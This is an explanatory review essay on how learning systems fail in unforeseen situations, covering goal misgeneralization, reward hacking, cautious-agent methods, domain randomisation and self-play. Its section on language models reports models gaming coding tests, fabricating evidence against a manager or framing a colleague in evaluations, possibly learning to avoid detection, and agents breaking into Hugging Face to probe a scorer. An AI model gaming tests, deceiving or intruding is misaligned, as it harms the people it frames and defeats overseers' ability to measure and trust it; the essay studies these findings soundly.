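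Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, and more variation helped further. This is encouraging, but the fix requires knowing that the coin's position is the problem. The training levels already varied a great deal in other ways, and none of that variation helped because it didn't include the coin's position.

Another experiment shows how hard it can be to find the right variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had given it no reason to prefer shape to colour, and a designer who thought of the object as "the line" might not have noticed that the program could learn to look for something yellow instead.

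Some evidence suggests that designers don't always have to identify the coincidence. *CoinRun* also describes a method called ACE, which kept learning in levels with randomly placed coins and correctly went for the coin without receiving any reward information there. However, it needed to encounter levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end. A similar method might help when a new hazard gives some warning, but a system can't learn from a situation it hasn't met.

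New information does not help a system that has not learned to use it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, it learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the program followed that one too and lost points at each mistake. Its past rewards were among its inputs, so it could have detected the losses and tried another order. It would have scored better by doing nothing, so this kind of failure is worse when the system is competent.

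Shah and colleagues also tested a program that never stopped learning. It earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While it was still clumsy, getting better at cutting always increased its reward. It then cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it cut them all down and, like the cleaning robot that broke on the stairs, could not recover.

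### Language models that learn to cheat

Language models now learn to write software partly by reinforcement learning, with automatic tests providing the reward. Like GenProg, they can pass the tests without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. More recently, researchers have worried that a model that learns to cheat at coding might also behave worse outside coding.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about how to pass them dishonestly. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end. The researchers then placed it in situations unrelated to coding tests. In one, it worked as an assistant at a trading firm, where it could invent evidence that a human manager had broken the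 rules. It had learned that the firm would expand its use of AI if one more manager turned out to have done so.

Misconduct in these situations increased as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had not learned to cheat. The reward for passing the tests was the same with and without this instruction, so the reward alone cannot explain what the model learned about how to behave elsewhere.

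Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare the model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke more favourably of cheating and held to this view in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models without the preparation, with average misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The model's stated view of cheating therefore didn't predict how learning to cheat would affect it.

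That result comes from one model in a setting designed to produce cheating, and another AI model judged its conduct. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, found a less regular pattern in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models on coding tasks, describing the possible cheats but telling the models not to use them. All four learned to cheat under most settings. In the four runs with the worst conduct, models framed a colleague in 4% to 27% of trials of a similar test, but gave bad answers to ordinary questions only a few per cent of the time. The largest model showed little increase in misconduct. The evidence that models readily learn to cheat is strong, but the effect on their wider conduct seems to depend heavily on the model and the training.

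Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

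| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do. METR also cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

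METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so visible, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It added that a future model with a cleaner record might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR concluded that they did so to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

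## Building in caution about what the reward leaves out, 2017 to 2025

The boat in CoastRunners kept circling because it was trained as if the score captured everything worth doing. Some researchers have tried to build systems that treat the reward as incomplete, so that they act cautiously around hazards it leaves out instead of ignoring them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as good evidence of what its designers want in the situations they had in mind, but poor evidence in any others.

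### Treating the written reward as evidence

The method describes each possible goal by a list of weights w, one for every feature of the world that might matter, such as a cleaned patch or a broken vase. It then estimates how likely each goal is, given the reward that the designers wrote:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the goal w before anyone sees the written reward. φ counts how often each feature occurs when the robot follows the written reward in the training setting, so w·φ measures how well that behaviour serves the goal. β measures how good the designers are at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward they could have written, which turns the result into a probability.

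Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot had only two rewards to choose from, one that ignores vases and one that penalises breaking them. When the robot practises in flats full of vases, it breaks one vase per run with the first reward and none with the second. The designers choose the first. With β at 1, designers who give a broken vase a weight of −3 would make this choice with probability e⁻³/(e⁻³ + 1), or about 5%. Designers who don't care about vases would make it half the time. If the robot started with even odds between the two kinds of designer, it would now assign a probability of about 91% to its designers not caring about vases.

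If the hazard is embers instead of vases, and the practice flats contain no embers, both rewards lead to the same behaviour there. Either kind of designer would then choose the first reward half the time, so the odds stay even, and the robot correctly concludes that it can learn nothing about embers from the missing penalty.

The method helps with harms that could not occur in training, but the same calculation shows where it can go wrong. If the robot broke vases throughout training and the designers never changed the reward, the method treats this as evidence that they approved.

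Being unsure about embers only matters if it changes what the robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average reward ignores the uncertainty altogether, because the robot acts exactly as if it were certain of the average weights. They instead draw a set of possible goals from the probabilities above and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. Suppose a short route costs 0.4 and crosses one square of an unknown kind, while a detour over familiar ground costs 0.8. The unknown square may be worth +10 or −10 with equal chance:

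| Route | If the square is worth +10 | If it is worth −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | +9.6 | −10.4 | −0.4 | −10.4 |
| Detour | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A robot that chooses by average reward takes the short route, and would do so whenever the chance of a good square was above 48%. One that chooses by the worst case takes the detour. It would do so even if it were 99% sure that the square was good, as long as it considered −10 possible, and would earn 10.2 less reward on average as a result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as a pool of lava.

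They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, but forgets that lava might exist. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the squares in the test maps. The researchers measured how often the robot entered the lava.

In the two simplest versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each feature. One version tested whether it would cross lava that the reward did not cover. The other tested for specification gaming, using two sensors whose readings always matched in training. On lava, one sensor registered grass and the other a target. The robot reliably avoided lava in both versions, and in the second it went to a target that both sensors registered.

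Real robots rarely have a ready-made indicator for a hazard nobody thought of. In the harder versions, the robot received only 50 numbers for each square, and their statistical pattern depended on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a formula fitted directly to these numbers, the method worked about as well as before. When a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava square for a target.

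Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison, because rewards are meaningful only relative to one another. If the starting square has a fixed value of zero, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure, which is a graceful way to fail. The researchers found that comparing each route with typical behaviour in training worked better in their tests. They think this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, so the result may not carry over to a place that is unfamiliar in many ways at once.

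Lavaland is good evidence that a system can respond sensibly to something its reward leaves out, because the robot had no penalty for lava and had never seen any. But the test contained only one kind of hazard, and the robot's sensors could distinguish it from safe ground. The method also depends on the true goal being among the candidates it evaluates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that registers terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of three colours expresses what the designer wants, so the method would have no correct answer to find.

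### Expecting the worst, with a mentor to help

A robot can also be wrong about what its actions will do. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that is cautious about this. It keeps a collection of *world-models*, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Each model's weight rises or falls with the accuracy of its predictions. A "95% pessimistic" agent takes the models with the largest weights until those weights add up to more than 95%, then picks the policy with the best worst-case return among those models.

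Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so it also has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their weights, and uses them to estimate the return the mentor could achieve. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case return is zero.

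Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, while the chance that the agent hands over to the mentor approaches zero. They also prove that, for any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it, even if the designers could not have described the event.

The proof uses an imaginary twin of the real world that is identical until the robot first brushes an ember across a rug, after which every reward is zero. Until then, both worlds produce the same observations, so no evidence can make the twin less likely relative to the real world. If the robot is pessimistic enough, the twin remains among the models it considers, and brushing the ember has a worst-case return of zero. The robot will choose another action if one has a better worst case, and will otherwise turn to the mentor.

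The probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole life is at least

1 − u/w

where u is the share of its belief that the agent ignores (5% for a 95% pessimistic agent) and w is the weight that the twin starts with. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires u to be one in 100 million. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help, because it can raise the weights of the real world and its twin together.

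The guarantee requires the agent's starting models to include the real world and the mentor's policy. A program must also be able to recognise the event within the same time and memory limits as the world-models. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with every world that a computer program could simulate, a collection large enough to make the first assumption harmless. This is the most direct answer in this literature to the missing list of possibilities. Nobody has to think of embers in advance, because the collection already includes a twin for every event that a program could recognise.

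No computer could work with that collection, so a practical version would need a much smaller one, and someone would have to decide what to include. Even in theory, the designers can't calculate how much pessimism is enough for an event they haven't thought of, because they don't know the weight of its twin. The weights of all the models add up to one, so at any given level of pessimism, only a limited number of twins can have enough weight for the guarantee to be meaningful.

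The agent has the same reason to avoid a harmless unprecedented event as a disastrous one, and Cohen and Hutter say that the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty. The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the agent is choosing better between familiar options, not discovering a new one like move 37. The result also covers only events that the agent causes. It might stop the robot from spreading a fire, but it doesn't provide a way to respond to a fire that has already started.

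### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a mentor but not the huge collection of world-models. At each step, the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. It never observes an action's probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the paper defines as any irreparable harm. The agent's chance of surviving the whole period is the product of these probabilities over every step. Being safe on average isn't enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

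Plaut and colleagues first prove that if an agent asks the mentor about only a small share of situations, then in the worst case catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of steps grows, even though the mentor would have avoided it completely. In this worst case, the possible situations fall into a great many small groups. Each group has one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and the right answer for one group gives no clue about the others. The agent therefore has to guess in most groups, and its small risks add up.

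Two further assumptions make success possible. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. The second assumption, *local generalisation*, is that advice remains nearly as good in similar situations:

loss of safety ≤ L × distance

The distance measures how much the present situation differs from the one in which the mentor gave the advice. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.02, following the old advice adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

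The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor's answers. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep learning. Otherwise it selects a candidate policy and checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If so, the agent takes that action. If not, it asks the mentor. Learning from the answers keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the damage from each one.

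Under these assumptions, the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's approaches zero as the number of steps T grows, and so does the share of steps at which the agent asks. How quickly this happens depends on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. The limit on the difference shrinks like T to the power −1/(2n + 1), and the limit on the number of questions grows like T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps give:

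| Measurements per situation | Factor in the limit on extra risk | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

These figures show how quickly the guarantee weakens, though they are not forecasts. With only ten measurements, the agent could still be asking on most steps, even after a million steps. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a practical system would need a much more compact description of its surroundings in which local generalisation still held.

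Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward. They illustrate the need for help with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and nothing indicates which is which, so an agent that can learn only by trying has no safe way to find out. Under similar assumptions, they prove that the average reward of an agent with a mentor can approach the mentor's while the agent's questions become rare, even if some mistakes are permanent and nobody ever returns it to the start.

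These results are more useful for new situations than for new kinds of danger. The agent asks for help when a situation is far from those it knows, but an ember that its sensors register as a dirty patch will seem close to thousands of other dirty patches. Lehman and colleagues similarly note that a new mushroom species may combine features of several edible ones and still be deadly, so it is wiser not to eat it. Local generalisation assumes that small differences like these are not dangerous.

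The mentor also has to know what to do. Plaut and colleagues measure success against the mentor's performance, so if the mentor has never seen the hazard either, the guarantee only means that the robot will do about as badly. They suggest that if no available mentor can act safely almost all the time, it may be better not to use such a system. Asking works well for embers because almost any adult knows what to do. That person supplies the information that the reward left out, as human writing would for a robot that had learned from it about broken vases.

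### Adding new states to the list

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that initially knows of only some of the states it might reach. Like most reinforcement learning programs of its kind, the agent estimates a value for each state it knows, meaning the reward it expects to collect from there on. When it reaches an unknown state, it permanently adds that state to its list and gives it the average value of the states it already knows. If the known states have values of 2, 4 and 9, the new one starts at 5. The agent's first action there is the one with the highest average value across the known states.

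Zhu and colleagues use the average because the learning method they adapt requires optimistic estimates, so that the agent doesn't permanently neglect something good. They assume a "homeland condition", that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known state. The estimates for known states are, if anything, too high, so their average is at least the true average, which under this assumption is at least the true value of the new state. The new state's estimate is therefore optimistic too. Multiplying the average by anything less than one could make that estimate too low.

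Zhu and colleagues measure performance by total *regret*, the reward the agent misses by not following the best possible policy from the beginning. They prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so with 100 times as many episodes, total regret is about ten times larger and the average per episode falls to about a tenth. For large numbers of episodes, this is comparable to the best results for agents that know every state in advance.

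This is an advance in describing how a list of possibilities can grow, but it offers little protection against danger. Each episode starts from the same initial state, whatever happened in the last one. If the cleaning robot finds a staircase, it treats the top step as an average piece of floor and does what usually works, which may be to drive forward. It loses one episode's reward and then returns to its starting point, whereas the fall would destroy a real robot. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues object to resets in general because resetting amounts to assuming that every error is recoverable.

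Even with resets, the guarantee does not cover the first encounter. A total over thousands of episodes can grow slowly even if the agent did something terrible the first time it reached each new state. The agent also learns how well it did from a reward it receives in every new state. If the reward does not account for embers, the agent will add the ember to its list but never learn that it matters. Zhu and colleagues have therefore described a way to cope with situations absent from training, provided that the agent can learn by failing without unacceptable harm.

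### What a robust agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that can robustly solve a decision task as conditions change must have learned a *causal model* of the process behind its data, regardless of its design or training. A causal model describes what would happen if something intervened in that process, as well as which things usually occur together.

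Suppose that in the practice flats the bathroom light is on whenever the bathroom floor is wet, because people have just showered. A robot that slows down when the light is on will do well there. But it will slip when someone showers in daylight with the light off, and waste time when someone leaves the light on by mistake. To do well however people use the light, it has to respond to the shower's effect on the floor and ignore the light. Someone who watched the robot under enough such changes could work out from its behaviour what it had learned about cause and effect.

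The program in CoinRun failed in a similar way because it relied on the coin's usual position. The theorem makes it unlikely that any design could avoid this failure without learning what causes what. However, it describes what a robust agent must have, not how to build one, and it does not guarantee that an agent with a causal model of its training will recognise a new hazard. A causal model covers only a particular set of variables, so one that leaves out embers makes no predictions about them.

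The proof also doesn't restrict the choice of goal, since the same causal model can be used to find the best policy for any objective that depends on its variables. A robot whose model predicts that its brush will scatter an ember and set fire to the curtains could use that prediction to prevent the fire or to start one. If its reward counts only clean patches, preventing the fire increases the reward only if the fire would interrupt the cleaning.

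### Evolution as a rival approach

Each of these methods requires someone to specify in advance the features that might matter, the possible worlds or a measure of similarity. Lehman and colleagues think this is a symptom of a deeper problem with the usual approach in machine learning, which they call "anticipate-and-train". Researchers collect a wide range of problems, add variations they think might arise later, train one policy until it stops improving, and release it into a world that keeps changing.

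They contrast this with "diversify-and-filter", which they see in evolution, markets and science. Many different solutions exist at once, new ones keep appearing, and unforeseen events eliminate those that cannot cope. Evolution has no theory of risk, yet zebra mussels from Europe reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and thrived in waters for which they had not evolved. Lehman and colleagues attribute such robustness to four conditions:

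- Lineages have to survive for very long periods, with no date after which failure stops counting.
- Evolution keeps producing a variety of ways to live, each of which is in effect a bet about the future.
- Every adaptation by one species creates new problems for others.
- Any part of an organism can change, including how it learns.

Reinforcement learning usually accounts poorly for harms that are distant, build up across episodes, or affect many copies of a policy at once. With a discount rate of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one, so distant consequences barely affect training. Training in separate episodes also misses damage that builds up between them. A robot might gain a little speed by wearing out its motors faster, which makes no difference within one run but shortens its life. Training also doesn't show how a single weakness can make hundreds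 of cars fail in the same rare weather when a company gives them all the same policy.

Lehman and colleagues are right that these assumptions are convenient fictions, and that a system may come to rely on them. Their stronger claim, that evolution shows a better way, is harder to accept, because life as a whole has survived every shock so far but a great many species have not. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years and then died out, partly because early jawed fish hunted and moved more efficiently. Zebra mussels are also a favourable example, since species that die in a new lake tend to go unnoticed. People who rely on a flood-control system need that particular system to work, and they gain little if a disaster only improves the next generation of designs.

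Evolution also has a clear signal, since lineages either persist or die out. Survival is an exact and complete measure of evolutionary success, much like the result of a game of Go, although it arrives very late. But it is a poor substitute for what people want. Zebra mussels thrived and blocked people's water intakes, and a program that evolved to persist might be similarly unwelcome.

Another reply is based on large language models, which owe much of their success to anticipate-and-train. Lehman and colleagues concede that very broad training data has made these models useful in many situations nobody planned for, and that the failures of current models keep changing, but they maintain that the models remain fragile in unfamiliar conditions. Models can be both widely useful and fragile, because a wide enough training distribution will contain something close to most new problems without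 containing every kind of danger.

They also object that Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as evidence comes in, require someone to first define the possible hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter can answer this in principle, because their largest collection of hypotheses includes every world a program could simulate. But nobody can run their agent with such a collection, so evolution has the advantage of having actually run.

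Letting failures happen in simulation may provide some of evolution's benefits without the losses. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different policies for the same ordinary task, then discarding those that fail on unusual test cases. People or language models would have to write those cases, so they would still need to anticipate the hazards. Agents could instead train in a simulated world where they continually create new problems for one another, but Lehman and colleagues knew of no work that had tested whether such worlds produce robustness to the unforeseen. Keeping several different policies in use would at least make a single hazard less likely to defeat them all, although filtering can remove a weak policy only after the hazard has struck.

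## Training against many opponents and in many worlds, 2017 to 2026

Many researchers accept that nobody can list every surprise, so they try to vary training widely enough that a real surprise will resemble something the system has already encountered. If the cleaning robot has practised in flats with ledges and sunken floors of many heights, it may treat its first staircase as another drop and stay back. The variety can come from opponents that keep finding new ways to win, as in self-play, or from a program that generates a new world for each practice run.

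### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a team of one to three hiders played against a team of one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Players could drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

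After that, each hider received a reward of 1 at every step if all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Players also lost 10 points for straying too far from the arena, but they earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. Their strategies nevertheless went through six stages:

| Stage | What the players learned | Games played by then |
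|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Shelters | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramps | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and climb in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
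| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

The reward stayed the same, but each team's success gave the other a new problem. Seekers had no use for a ramp while the hiders were running in the open. Once the hiders had shelters, a seeker that happened to climb over a wall earned far more reward than one that stayed outside, so training reinforced climbing. The hiders then benefited from moving the ramps. Baker and colleagues call such a sequence an *autocurriculum*, because the competitors create the lessons for one another.

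Box surfing surprised the researchers, who had expected no further strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The simulation let players push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground, so a player who stood on a box and held on to it could make the box move too. Some hiders also left the arena behind a shield of boxes. The researchers count surfing as one of the six strategies, but also list it among the unwanted behaviours that better environments should prevent.

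In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, they used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

Variety in the arena was essential to this progress, but as in CoinRun, what varied mattered more than how much it varied. All six stages still appeared with one player on each team and a fixed number and shape of boxes, but only two appeared when the researchers also removed the walls.

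The trained players' reward also fell only gradually when the researchers used four to six hiders or added a third and fourth ramp, which was more than the players had met in training. These tests changed only the number of familiar elements. To see whether the players had learned anything more general, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks in the same simulated physics and compared them with untrained networks and with networks that had earned rewards for exploring. The hide-and-seek players did best on three tasks, by a small margin. When they had to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than an untrained network, although they had been building shelters for millions of games. The researchers suspect that the skills were too entangled with the original game for the players to reuse them easily. They also acknowledge that their arena allows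 a limited number of strategies, probably no more than the six they found.

### A robot hand and many simulated worlds

Training in a simulator creates another problem, because the simulator never matches the real world exactly. *Domain randomisation* deals with this by changing the simulator's properties from one practice run to the next. If friction, weight and lighting vary enough, real conditions may fall within the range.

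In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used this approach to train a humanoid hand. Existing software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the policy only had to learn to handle the cube. It received a reward for moving the cube closer to the next required position, 5 points for reaching that position and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. It trained entirely in simulation, accumulating roughly 13,000 years of experience.

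In earlier work, the researchers had set the range of each property by hand. Their new method, *automatic domain randomisation*, widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Training starts in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real robot. Each property therefore has an upper and a lower limit that are equal.
2. The method picks a property and sets it to one of its limits, while the other properties take random values from within their ranges.
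3. After enough trials, it averages the policy's results at that limit. If they exceed a threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. If they fall below a lower threshold, it moves the limit back in.
4. It keeps repeating this while the policy trains on worlds drawn from the current ranges.

Suppose friction starts at exactly 1 and the step is 0.1. Once the hand manages well at 1, the range becomes 1 to 1.1. It then has to succeed at 1.1 before it practises at 1.2. The method measures the overall variety of the worlds by

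variety = (1/d) Σ log(upper limit − lower limit)

where the sum runs over all the properties and d is how many there are. Doubling the width of every range raises the variety by about 0.69. But d stays the same however long training lasts, so the method can make friction more extreme without ever adding a property that the researchers left out.

Akkaya and colleagues suggest why this could still help with conditions that nobody simulated. A network has limited capacity, so it can't memorise a separate solution for every world once there are enough of them. If it has a memory of recent events, it can do better by inferring during each run how the current world behaves and adjusting to it. A hand that has learned to detect slipping and tighten its grip might cope with an oily cube, even if nobody included oil in the simulator. The researchers report clear signs that their policy learned to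 adjust in this way, and the hand could solve a real cube.

Much of the preparation was less automatic, however. The researchers compared the real fingers with the simulated ones, found that the joints moved differently, and rebuilt that part of the simulator, which improved performance significantly. They rounded the edges of the simulated cube because sharp edges made its faces too hard to turn. They also disturbed the simulation with random networks to stand in for physical effects they had not modelled. People had therefore looked for differences between the simulator and the real robot, and had found some of the important ones before the final test.

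### Choosing worlds by regret

Random generation produces many worlds that are too easy to teach anything. A program that simply tried to make worlds as hard as possible would have the opposite problem, since the hardest worlds are those in which nobody can succeed. One solution is to choose the worlds in which the agent's regret is highest:

regret = best achievable return − the agent's own return

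The best achievable return is usually unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) estimates it with a second agent. Its method, PAIRED, lets both agents make several attempts in the same world and calculates

regret ≈ max U(second agent) − average U(agent in training)

where U is the return from one attempt. For the cleaning robot, this might give:

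| Practice flat | Second robot's best return | Average return of the robot in training | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All the dirt is behind a locked door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most of the dirt is beyond a raised doorstep | 8 | 3 | 5 |

A third learning program designs the flats and is trained to maximize regret, so it builds more flats with doorsteps rather than the bare room or the locked door. The robot reduces its regret by learning to cross the doorsteps. Once it crosses them as well as the second robot does, the designing program can raise regret only by finding something else that the robot handles badly.

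Suppose training works perfectly and the robot's true regret is at most 1 in every flat that the designing program can build. The robot then comes within one point of the best possible return in each of them, even if nobody knows which kind of flat it will meet or how likely each kind is. Limiting regret this way is a sensible goal when probabilities are unavailable, but it covers only the flats that the program can build.

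The estimate also depends on the second robot. If neither robot can cross a doorstep, both get zero, so the method treats the flat like the one with the locked door and ignores a problem that a better robot could solve. It also ignores broken vases, because breaking one doesn't lower either robot's return and so adds no regret.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, extends the idea to opponents. A racing track may be easy against one driver and difficult against another, so his method, MAESTRO, searches for combinations of world and opponent with high regret. It keeps a population of opponents, each with its own collection of difficult worlds. Over time, it chose levels with denser walls in a laser-tag game and tracks with more sharp turns in a car-racing game. Samvelyan tested the trained agents on levels designed by people, including Formula 1 circuits.

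He also used regret to examine TiZero, a football-playing program that had already finished training. This method started TiZero from many positions on a simulated pitch and compared its results with those of other policies. It kept the positions where TiZero did worst by comparison and altered them slightly to look for worse ones. The search found varied weaknesses, some involving the offside rule. Such a search is valuable because it can find failures that the builders hadn't thought of, but everything it finds is still a position in a football match.

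### New goals in XLand

The hand and the hide-and-seek players each had one goal. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind varied the goal as well in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). They built XLand, a collection of simulated three-dimensional worlds in which players search for objects, carry them and interfere with one another.

Each goal combines simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near an opponent", drawn from a set of about 200. A goal can require several conditions at once and can offer alternatives. For example, a player might have to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or keep an opponent in sight. With three alternatives of three conditions each, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A small arena of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. The agent is told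 its goal and receives a reward of 1 for each step at which the goal is satisfied, up to 900 steps.

Stooke and colleagues found that training on a fixed mixture of tasks did not work well enough. They therefore changed the mixture as the agents improved and trained several generations, each starting from what the previous one had learned. The final agent earned some reward in every held-out level that people could solve. It also performed well at games excluded from its training, including a version of Capture the Flag. It had played 700,000 training games of other kinds by then. When the agent did poorly at a new task, about 30 minutes of further training often improved it greatly, while training from scratch often failed completely.

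Earning some reward in every level is a low standard, since it doesn't require a good score. More interestingly, when the agent had no ready method for reaching a goal, it tried things until it detected that it had succeeded. This would be useful in an unfamiliar place, but it worked because the agent had an exact definition of success.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, could improve over several attempts at the same task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 hand-written, held-out tasks. On most tasks, both improved with more attempts. AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few attempts. One version of the comparison divides each group's results by its own best score, so it measures how quickly each improved, not which played better.

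This is good evidence of competence in situations that weren't in training. It is stronger than the hide-and-seek evidence because AdA had to work out unfamiliar tasks as quickly as people did. But AdA could fail and try again, which the cleaning robot can't do on a staircase.

### Strategies that language models propose

All of these agents started with little or no knowledge of the world, which is one reason they needed so much practice. Researchers have recently combined self-play with language models, which have learned a great deal from human writing. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model write each player's strategy as a computer program. The model then received the program's results against an opponent and wrote a new program.

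They tested this on Car Tag, a pursuit game in which the pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply. The evader wins if it avoids capture for 1,000 steps. The most successful version of the method kept a growing collection of strategies for each side. It added a new program if it was unlike any in the collection. Otherwise, the new program competed with the most similar one, and the method kept only the better of the two. This stops the search from abandoning an unusual approach just because a familiar one currently scores higher.

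After writing 250 programs for each side, this version had produced pursuers at least as good as two human-designed ones and an evader as good as the best human-designed one. Some programs predicted where the opponent was heading, and others searched through possible moves, much as AlphaGo does. However, the differences between versions in this contest were not statistically significant. The language model also wrote strong pursuers without seeing any results, although its evaders were weaker. Dharna and colleagues suggest that it had already learned these techniques from textbooks and published code, which makes Car Tag weak evidence of discovery. In their second test, a text-based game, the model did much worse without feedback, so the search seems to have contributed more there.

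*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a similar experiment with hide-and-seek. Its players were copies of a pretrained model that acted by writing short programs. After every five games, each side reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote notes for its next round. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect too:

| | Baker and colleagues | *AgentGarten* |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | None | General knowledge of objects and tools |
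| What players perceive | Positions and speeds of visible objects | Generated first-person images |
| Teams | One to three players a side, acting together | One hider, then one seeker |
| What changes with practice | The network's values | Written notes |
| Shelters appear | After about 25 million games | By round 4 (20 games) |
| Ramps appear | After about 100 million games | By round 10 (50 games) |

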